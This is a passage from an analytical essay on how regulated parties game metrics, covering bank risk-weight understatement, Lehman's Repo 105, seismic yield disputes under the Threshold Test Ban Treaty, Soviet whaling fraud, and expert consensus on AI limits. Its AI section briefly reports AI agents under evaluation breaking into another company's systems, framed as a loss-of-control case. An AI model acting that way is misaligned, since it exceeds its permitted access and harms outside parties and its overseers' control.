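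The bias was largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest, for whom a small reduction in PD cuts required capital the most. In the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest PDs, banks reported an average PD of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent of the loans defaulted. Banks needed 1.9 euros of capital for every 100 euros of unsecured lending in this group, while the actual default rate implied 6.1 euros. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower PDs than other banks did for the same company. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the model-based loans by 34.7 billion euros, or 76 per cent.

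The probabilities of default (PDs) that did not affect capital were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Donald Campbell saw a similarly clean record in the Chicago census, where nobody had much to gain from a false figure.

It is harder to establish whether the banks knew about the extra risk. They charged an average of 8.8 per cent interest on the model-based loans, against 7.9 per cent on the others, which suggests that they took the risk into account when setting prices. However, the register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

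Other findings are evidence against crude falsification. PDs did not fall significantly when an existing loan moved to the new rules, and most of the bias came from loans that banks made after the reform. Loan officers may have left unfavourable impressions of a borrower out of the model, which a supervisor would struggle to prove. A winner's curse could also have produced bias without any dishonesty. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company offers it the best terms and wins the loan, so its new loans go disproportionately to companies whose risk its model underestimates. Behn and colleagues think the interest rates are evidence against the winner's curse as the whole explanation, but they also stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. The larger of the 45 banks understated PDs less than the smaller ones, which does not fit a simple story of powerful banks outwitting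 their supervisors.

The banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that did not. They expanded lending most to borrowers with low probabilities of default (PDs), as the reform intended, but they also understated those borrowers' risk the most.

### Weak banks and low risk weights

The German pattern appears elsewhere, though in less detailed data. *The manipulation of basel risk-weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries and found that risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets once supervisors approved a bank's models. Some fall was expected because Basel II offered banks a modest discount, and those with the most to gain had the most reason to apply. The VoxEU article *Capital adequacy and hidden risk* explains that the decline was concentrated among weakly capitalised banks, which is better evidence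 of manipulation than the fall itself. The study's measure covers a bank's whole balance sheet, so it cannot show that any particular loan was riskier than its weight implied.

Average risk weights at Europe's 50 largest banking groups also fell between 2008 and 2014, while credit risk rose in most countries, according to VoxEU. This trend alone is weak evidence of gaming, because banks that had just been through a crisis had good reason to buy safer assets.

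Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York avoided that problem in 2014 by studying syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Each bank in the syndicate reports its own PD for the same company. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs, and a given bank's estimates tended to drop as its capital did, so permanently worse models at some banks cannot fully explain the pattern. The differences were large enough to improve the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by up to a third. The low-capital banks' PDs also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates. But comparing banks does not show which one is right, and a bank under strain might sincerely be too optimistic about its borrowers.

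### What losses reveal, and when

Nobody can observe a company's probability of default (PD), whereas uranium enrichment is a physical property that a second laboratory can measure and confirm. A company either defaults or it doesn't, so only a long record of many companies shows whether the PD estimates were right.

Suppose a bank reports a probability of default (PD) of 0.38 per cent for 1,000 borrowers when the true figure is 0.54 per cent. It would expect 3.8 defaults a year but would average about 5.4. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 2, so one year's defaults provide almost no evidence of whether the estimate is right. A supervisor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants a 95 per cent chance of catching the error needs about 19,000 borrower-years of data, or 19 years of this portfolio. This assumes that borrowers default independently, but in practice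 defaults cluster in recessions, so the supervisor would need even more data.

Behn and colleagues could see the bias because they pooled almost 238,000 observations of model-based loans. Supervisors assessed hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. Banks can also record losses late, which overstates capital, the numerator of the ratio. When the European Central Bank reviewed the books of 25 German banks in 2013, the banks had to set aside about 3 billion euros more for bad corporate loans.

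Trading risk is easier to check, because markets produce a profit or loss every day. Under the rules that applied in the 2000s, a bank estimated its value at risk, a loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions, meaning days with a larger loss. The bank multiplied its estimate by 3 to get the capital it needed. The multiplier rose to 3.4 at five exceptions in a year and reached its maximum of 4 at ten.

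This check is quick but imprecise. An accurate model produces five or more exceptions in about 11 per cent of years. A model that understates risk, so that losses exceed its estimate on 2 per cent of days instead of the proper 1 per cent, still produces four or fewer in about 44 per cent of years. The penalty was also limited. Even at the maximum multiplier, a bank that understated its risk by more than a quarter would need less capital than with an accurate model, unless its supervisor ordered it to change the model.

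In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that a fall in a bank's equity led to substantially more of these exceptions in the next quarter, especially when the whole financial system was under stress. Turbulent markets could produce both results without any deceit, since they erode equity and cause even models built in good faith to fail. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at the step in the penalties, where the benefit of underreporting suddenly changes, and found further support for the idea that banks underreported risk to save capital. This is good evidence that incentives influenced the numbers across banks on average, but it doesn't show that any particular bank underreported its risk.

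### Quarter-ends and labels

A bank can also improve its ratio without changing a model, by choosing what is on its books on the reporting date. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, did this with a transaction it called Repo 105. In an ordinary repo, a bank sells securities and agrees to buy them back a few days later. This is effectively a short loan with the securities as collateral, so they stay on the bank's balance sheet. Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 it received in cash, and used the difference to justify treating the deal as a sale. Shortly before the quarter ended, it used the cash to pay off other debts, which shrank its balance sheet. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed again to buy the securities back.

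Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Repo 105 had removed about 50 billion dollars from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of May 2008. Lehman told investors that its net assets were 12.1 times its equity, but the figure would have been 13.9 without Repo 105. The evidence of intent is much stronger here than in the statistical studies, because the transactions cost more than ordinary repos, they clustered around reporting dates, and employees described them in e-mails as window dressing.

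Lehman improved a simple leverage ratio this way, one that used no risk weights or models. A simple metric may be harder to game with a model, but it is as vulnerable as a complex one to transactions timed around reporting dates.

Regulators can make this much harder by using averages. If a bank cuts its assets by 100 for a single day, a year-end figure falls by 100, but a daily average over the year falls by only 0.27. In 2015, Benjamin Munyan of the US Office of Financial Research showed that dealers owned by foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of the American repo market at each quarter-end. Many of these banks reported their leverage as of the last day of the quarter, whereas American banks reported averages and so had less reason to withdraw.

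Banks still make temporary adjustments at year-end to lower their capital requirements. The largest American banks must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, based on their size and their links to other institutions. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would use yearly averages for several of the indicators that determine the surcharge, to reduce the incentive for these adjustments. The surcharge would also rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. A bank with a trillion dollars of risk-weighted assets can now reduce its required capital by 5 billion dollars by falling just below a threshold on 31 December. With the smaller steps, the reduction would be 1 billion dollars.

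Banks can also lower their capital requirements by fitting their promises to lend into a more lenient category. Under Basel I, a promise to lend 100 counted as 50 if it ran for more than a year and as nothing if it ran for a year or less, so banks made promises that lasted 364 days. Basel II narrowed the gap by counting the shorter promises at 20 per cent, according to Grant Thornton Ireland's *The Tower of Basel III*. The 364-day promise broke no rule, so regulators could discourage it only by changing the categories. The same problem could arise if AI companies classified their own computing work.

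### What a cruder number costs

By March 2016 the Basel Committee was proposing to ban models for some kinds of loan. Thomas Hoenig, then vice-chairman of the American deposit insurer, called the model-based approach "usually gamed pretty easily", as reported in *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs*. The final version of Basel III, which the committee agreed in December 2017, kept most models but put limits on them.

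One limit is the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without risk weights. Basel III sets the minimum at 3 per cent for Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses while a bank is still operating. The minimum against risk-weighted assets is 6 per cent. Leaving extra buffers aside, the leverage ratio becomes the tighter limit once a bank's average risk weight falls below 50 per cent. Below that point, a model that produces lower risk weights no longer reduces the capital the bank needs.

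The drawback, which also led to Basel II, is that the leverage ratio requires the same capital for safe and risky assets. A bank with 100 in government bonds and a bank with 100 in unsecured business loans both need capital of 3. If the leverage ratio is the binding limit, a bank can swap its bonds for risky loans and earn more without needing more capital.

How much accuracy this sacrifices seems to depend on conditions. *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2020) compared how well the two ratios predicted bank failure in the crisis of 2007–2010. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, but the leverage ratio was more reliable when that risk was high, which is when supervisors most need a good predictor. For other banks, the two did about equally well. According to the Institute of Economic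 Affairs' *Basel RWA and rules of thumb in risk management*, Andy Haldane, formerly of the Bank of England, argued that simple leverage ratios predict risk no worse than risk-based measures.

Experts also disagree about how much capital banks should hold. They accept that more capital absorbs more losses, but the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig have argued for equity of 20 to 30 per cent of total assets, several times what Basel III requires. Bankers reply that such a requirement would make loans scarcer and more expensive.

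The output floor keeps the models but limits how much they can save. A bank calculates its weighted assets twice, with its models and with the committee's standard weights, and uses

weighted assets = the larger of (model total) and (72.5 per cent of standard total).

In the opening example, the standard total is 100 and the model total is 60. The floor raises the denominator to 72.5, so the ratio drops from 13.3 to 11.0 per cent. The same happens to a bank whose loans are as safe as its model estimates, and once it is at the floor it gains nothing by making them safer.

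The floor would also leave much of the German problem unsolved. The model-based loans there had an average risk weight of 49.0 per cent, about 80 per cent of the 61.6 per cent average for loans under the standard rules. That ratio is above the floor, although the two groups contained different loans. Because the floor applies to a bank's total, cautious figures in one portfolio can offset a large understatement in another. Basel III also sets a minimum PD of 0.05 per cent, but the safest quarter of the German loans already averaged 0.06 per cent.

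Supervisors can also compare banks by asking them to rate the same borrowers. The Basel Committee did this with 32 large banks in 2013 and found that differences in modelling alone could move a bank's capital ratio by up to 2 percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10 per cent. Most banks were closer to the benchmark, and the committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights to real differences in what banks owned. Such comparisons reveal outliers, but not optimism that every bank shares. Checking the models themselves takes far more work. The European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, finishing in 2021, and reported that the resulting corrections added about 275 billion euros to the banks' risk-weighted assets.

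In a stress test, the regulator does the calculation instead of the bank. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to project each large bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession, then sets part of the bank's capital requirement based on the result. Banks complained that the models were secret and the results erratic. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Michelle Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had told Congress in June that greater openness would help outsiders find weaknesses in the models, but it may also help banks find assets whose risks the models underestimate.

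### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has applied most of the final Basel III rules since January 2025. Its output floor started at 50 per cent, is 55 per cent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, though concessions for some loans will last beyond then. The European Commission postponed the new rules on trading risk first to 2026 and then to 2027. The United Kingdom postponed its whole package until January 2027. Both said they wanted to see what the United States would do, to avoid putting their own banks at a disadvantage.

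American regulators' latest proposal, published in March 2026, would stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk. This remedy for the problem in the German data is less drastic than it sounds, because these banks already have to calculate their ratios with both their own models and the standard method, and the standard method sets the binding requirement for most of them, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026).

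The new standard weights would also leave some room for judgement. A loan to an investment-grade company would get a weight of 65 per cent instead of 100, and regulators estimate that 53 per cent of the largest banks' corporate exposures would qualify. American law limits how far regulators can rely on credit rating agencies, so banks would largely classify the loans themselves.

For trading risk, banks could still use models with a supervisor's approval, but the proposal would reverse the Basel floor by making the standard calculation a maximum for the capital requirement instead of a minimum. If the standard method gives 100 and the model gives 60, the bank would use 60. If the model gives 130, the bank would use 100. A bank could therefore lower its requirement by using an optimistic model.

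The proposals, together with other recent changes, would lower the core capital that the largest banks must hold by about 4.8 per cent, or 42 billion dollars. Michael Barr, the only Fed governor who voted against them, counted more than 20 significant departures from Basel III that weaken it, and warned of an international "race to the bottom".

The US Basel III proposal set no compliance date, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) note in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. On 1 December Bowman said the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The board is due to vote on 10 December, according to Gayed's (2026) investment newsletter, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*. Small American banks can already avoid risk weights by choosing to meet a leverage ratio of 8 per cent instead, an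 option that regulators opened to more of them by relaxing the terms in April.

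## What experts must agree on before a number can bind

Scientific consensus on a metric has three parts: measurement, harm and the limit. Experts can agree on one without agreeing on the others.

Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by the late 1990s. Scientists still disagreed about what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, and some attributed it to winds. Research aircraft were flying into the hole that month and their measurements pointed to chlorine, but the results came too late for the negotiators. Still, governments could count tonnes of CFCs, and many scientists already expected the gases to destroy ozone eventually.

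Supervisors negotiated the 8 per cent minimum for bank capital without an agreed calculation of how many bank failures that limit would prevent.

Both numbers came into force anyway. A measurement dispute did much more damage to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, even though the treaty limits a physical quantity and its two parties had more experience with nuclear explosions than anyone else.

### The treaty and its limit

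Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in July 1974. It bars the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, which is the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. That is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The 150-kiloton limit was a political choice, as van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification*. The director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on it. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. The highest was probably chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme.

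The United States and the Soviet Union both said they were observing the 150-kiloton limit from 1976, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. The argument that followed was about whether Soviet tests stayed below the limit.

### From ground movement to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out P waves, pressure waves that travel through the body of the Earth. Stations thousands of kilometres away record them, and seismologists calculate

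magnitude = log₁₀(A ÷ T) + distance correction,

where A is the size of the ground movement in nanometres and T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the ground movement adds 0.3 to the magnitude.

To convert magnitude into yield, seismologists need recordings of explosions whose yield they already know. The Americans had these mainly from their own test site in Nevada. Their official formula was secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give one for large explosions in Nevada:

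log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. By this formula their yield was 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

But the formula works only where the deep rock resembles Nevada's. The upper mantle there is unusually hot, and hot rock weakens P waves that pass through it. The mantle under the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is cooler, so distant stations record a higher magnitude for an explosion there than for an identical one in Nevada.

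The United States had evidence of this from one of its own tests. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on the Alaskan island of Amchitka, which also lies above cooler mantle. The Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

The remedy is to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the formula. For a magnitude of 6.2, a correction of 0.2 lowers the estimated yield from 630 to 355 kilotons, a correction of 0.35 lowers it to 230, and a correction of 0.45 lowers it to 173. The seismologist Lynn Sykes later derived a formula for the Soviet site from explosions with announced yields, which gives about 150 kilotons for the same magnitude.

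Seismologists could estimate the correction without Soviet help. Explosions also produce Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and largely bypass the hot mantle. For 33 Soviet tests, Evernden and Marsh found that yields based on P waves and the Nevada formula were three to four times as high as yields based on Rayleigh waves. The two estimates agreed after a correction of about 0.35 for the Soviet Arctic site and about 0.45 for the Kazakhstan site. A separate method, based on how long P waves take to arrive, also gave 0.45 for Kazakhstan. With these corrections, the estimated total yield of all Soviet underground tests falls from 59 megatons to 19.

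### Why lawful tests looked like violations

Researchers demonstrated the effect in the early 1970s, but the US government did not accept it until 1977. Even then, the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh put the official value at 0.2.

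If the true figure was 0.45, this caution doubled every estimate, so a lawful test of 100 kilotons would have looked like one of 205. From 1981 until 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, examined the accusation in 1988. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it when analysts used the same method. With a correction of 0.35, estimates for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan averaged 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh used a larger correction but still got about 175 kilotons for the largest tests because they used a different formula. They thought small errors in the formula or differences in the rock probably explained the excess.

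Some of the confusion came from mixing up two kinds of error. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. This error is random. If several independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, combining n of them reduces it to

K^(1/√n).

Two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 therefore give a combined uncertainty of a factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. But if the correction is too small, it shifts every estimate based on P waves in the same direction, and averaging more of them does not remove that error.

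In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or below, and the same chance of registering above 600. A country planning to cheat therefore could not count on its tests being underestimated. The treaty's negotiators also knew that bombs do not always explode with the planned yield, so they agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

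### The experiment of 1988

The treaty's protocol already contained a solution. It required each country to give the other the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct part of its test sites, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and senators held off on ratifying because they doubted the measurements that the data would have improved. The countries exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years late.

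The Reagan administration wanted a different method, CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued for a method of this kind on the grounds that distant seismic stations were not accurate enough to verify the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed, concluding that seismic estimates would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 after calibration, the same accuracy that supporters of CORRTEX claimed for it. But an error of one metre in the cable's distance from the bomb can change the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons.

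In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. For the Nevada explosion, CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States in breach of the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured 140. The American ambassador said the yield was clearly below the limit. He may well have been right, since a reading of 163 with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 is compatible with a true yield of 125, and the Americans were then relying on the same allowance for error that the Soviets had needed earlier.

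More data followed in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A station in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones, and its readings matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. In February 1990 the American government's annual report on Soviet compliance dropped the phrase "likely" violation, though it still said that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with leading to ratification in December, though the end of the Cold War must have helped too.

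Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute was mostly a pretext. The agencies that judged whether test limits could be verified also opposed further limits, and a former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues valued CORRTEX because discussing it used up time. Paine was hardly neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But studies at Livermore, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

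Seismologists did not all agree on the exact correction, but by the late 1970s there was strong evidence that the official one was too small. Scientific panels kept recommending a larger one, and the government raised it several times. The changes could take so long because the treaty set a limit in kilotons without saying how to calculate kilotons from a seismic wave, so each government used its own formula. The parties to the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by writing each chemical's weighting factor into the treaty.

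### Whether consensus has to come first

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set binding limits on CFCs before experts agreed on everything. An agreement can also produce the consensus it needs. The Protocol required its parties to convene expert panels and to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, using the panels' findings. The first assessments came out in 1989. In 1990 the parties replaced the plan to halve CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. The panels' findings were one reason for these changes, and chemical companies' work on substitutes was another.

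The treaty already defined production and consumption, so these panels did not have to work out how to count CFCs. They mainly strengthened agreement on harm, which gave the parties grounds for a stricter limit. The IPCC has done more for measurement, through its guidelines for national inventories, but it has not produced an agreed limit for each country.

A standing panel can also be slow or wrong. The ozone treaty's technical panel wrongly expected feedstock emissions to fall, and the parties have still not closed that loophole. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) notes that the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each round of reports. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, which makes the findings harder for them to disown, but approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised.

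The three parts of consensus therefore seem to matter at different times. Parties can negotiate a limit and revise it later, and they can act on a rough understanding of the harm. But they need to agree on how to measure the quantity before one accuses another of a breach, because afterwards each side will prefer the method that favours it. The test ban negotiators understood this and planned a calibration, but mistakenly made it wait for ratification.

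### What experts agree on about AI

Two international bodies now assess the science of AI for governments. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations advise the report's chair, and the writers are expected to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, wrote in the 2024 interim version that experts disagreed about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, especially those of future systems.

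More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. They agreed that general-purpose AI can already contribute to some harms, such as cyberattacks, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. So they partly agree about harm, and they agree that measurement is not good enough. The report makes no policy recommendations, including on where to set a limit.

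The United Nations General Assembly established the newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in August 2025. Its 40 members published a preliminary report in July. They describe evaluation methods as underdeveloped and the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic". They warn that by the time governments have good evidence, it may be too late to act on it. Like the safety report, theirs offers evidence without prescribing policy.

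In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a press release about the brief, Bengio says the incident met three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the brief, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as reassurance either. The panel thus agrees on how harm could come about but leaves open how likely it is.

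Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two bodies' findings are not fully independent of each other. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) also criticise the panel for describing its report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail, without saying how much agreement counts as consensus or where its members differed. They add that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems but uses such evidence itself. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea. A government accused of breaching an AI limit could use the same points to reject the panel's judgement. The panel has time to answer them before its next annual report, due for a UN meeting in May 2027.

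Experts also disagree widely about the size of the harm. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. AI has advanced a great deal since, so their views may have changed.

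Experts have come closest to agreeing on a limit in their statements about "red lines". Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Beijing in March 2024 and listed things that no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. They also ruled out systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

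These signatories agree that limits should exist, and the Beijing group also agrees roughly on what to forbid. But they chose to sign, so they do not represent the whole field, and neither statement contains a number that could serve as a metric. An inspector would need to know how large a loss counts as serious, which test shows whether a system could cause one, and what result counts as failure, none of which the Beijing statement specifies.

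*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI lacks the kind of measurement arms control depends on. When a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, a reading any trained expert could check. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable way to detect beforehand that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to understand how these systems work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

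Acceptance by all experts is too high a standard, since yield estimates did not meet it either. The argument also applies less to training compute, which is a count of physical operations, although experts disagree about how closely it tracks what a system can do. The argument is most persuasive for dangerous capabilities. Seismologists could tell that the Nevada formula was wrong when it gave 300 kilotons for Longshot, because radiochemical analysis gives the yield of a nuclear explosion to within about 10 per cent. Nobody has a similar reference value for an AI system's ability to help build a weapon. If two governments tested the same system and got the same result, both could still be wrong.

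*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. An AI agreement could do this by requiring joint tests and shared data from the day it is signed, before the parties have agreed on a limit.

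## Whether the number or the treaty around it prevented cheating

A simple argument credits good metrics with good behaviour:

1. Some treaty metrics were easy to measure, costly to fake and backed by expert agreement.
2. The parties to those treaties mostly complied.
3. Therefore the metrics explain the compliance.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because something other than the metric may have prevented cheating. Cheating is worthwhile when G > C + pP, where G is the gain from cheating, C is the burden of disguising it, p is the probability of detection, and P is the penalty. A good metric raises C and p. But if G is only 10 and C is 20, nobody cheats even without inspectors, so a perfect record is no evidence that the metric was good.

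### Treaties that require little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that states usually comply with treaties because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than others and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras may be playing easier pieces.

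A treaty's "depth", in their terms, is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model has two countries that each charge a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut above about 37 per cent. States unwilling to punish one another should therefore end up with shallow treaties that they comply with very well.

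The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze US and Soviet land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Launchers are easy to count, but neither side had much reason to hide any under these limits.

Downs and colleagues also say that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. This objection has some force against the original promise to halve CFCs, but less against the complete phase-out that replaced it.

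Their main target was the work of Abram Chayes, a law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) had argued that nobody can establish empirically how well states comply in general, and that "states usually comply" and "states cheat when it suits them" are both working assumptions. They thought the first more useful because many breaches are not deliberate. For example, a treaty may be ambiguous, or a government may lack the means to carry it out.

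They also had an answer to the point about punishment. A state that expects others to discover a violation expects to gain less from it, so discovery can deter cheating even without sanctions. If discovery wipes out the gain, cheating pays only when

(1 − p)G > C + pP.

With G = 100, C = 20 and no penalty, cheating brings a net loss once p exceeds 0.8. On this view, a very good metric could secure compliance by itself, even with a deep treaty. But a state often keeps the gain after it is caught, since a warship built in breach of a treaty is still usable after the breach is reported. Downs and colleagues reply that detection matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. They cite the 1920s and 1930s, when American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese violations of naval limits, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

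### Substitutes and trade bans

Countries had economic reasons to join the ozone treaty and comply with it. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs within a few years, which reduced the gain from cheating, and a fund helped developing countries pay for the switch. The treaty also barred its parties from trading in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a government that stayed out to avoid the limits would have lost suppliers and customers.

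These measures might have worked with a much cruder metric. The illegal CFC-11 production in China also suggests that the metric did not prevent cheating by itself, since some foam makers still found the banned chemical worth using despite the official figures. But the metric probably helped make the trade ban workable. Customs officers can check a shipment against a list of chemicals, but they could not have enforced a ban on trade with countries that "damage the ozone layer".

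### Whales that only the whalers counted

The second premise, that parties mostly complied, is also weaker than it looks. In a 1993 footnote, Chayes and Chayes wrote that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully" with their quotas, and that whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. The quotas were too high, but a year later the Russian scientist Alexei Yablokov revealed that the Soviet Union had been falsifying its catches for decades.

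Dead whales are about as easy to count as any regulated quantity can be, but Soviet fleets still misreported their catches. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that the fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, a third, out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. They also reported about 8,000 more fin whales than they had caught, possibly to make the number of whales match the amount of oil and meat.

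Soviet whalers knew the true catch figures, which the industry kept in secret reports. The declarations were easy to falsify because the whales died far out at sea and the inspectors on board were also Soviet. The inspectors mostly helped the fleets meet their production targets, which planners in Moscow set without regard to the international limits.

The fraud also misled the scientists. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reporting them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take females, which were already severely depleted.

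In 1954 Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships, but none came aboard until 1972. Soviet delegates spent much of the intervening time finding reasons for delay. They demanded a new division of the quotas first, and at one point would accept observers only from communist countries. A secret Soviet report from 1961 explains why. It said that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in breach of the rules, and predicted that observers would end those catches. This is unusually good evidence that independent measurement matters, because the people making the forecast were the ones cheating and had no outside audience to persuade.

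The forecast was roughly right. Large-scale illegal whaling stopped once the observers arrived, although this may be partly because several whale populations had already collapsed. Some falsification continued. The observers on Soviet ships were Japanese, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that some observers knew about the illegal catches and went along with them.

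Many members of the commission had suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, but none formally objected. Observers made cheating more likely to be detected, but the treaty's members had shown little willingness to punish anyone.

### Three inspections or seven

States also choose which treaties to sign. If they sign only those they can verify, the existing treaties are a selected sample, and nobody can observe how the same states would have behaved under limits that were harder to check. This selection is imperfect, since states signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any inspections. But whether tests could be verified determined which ones the first nuclear test ban covered.

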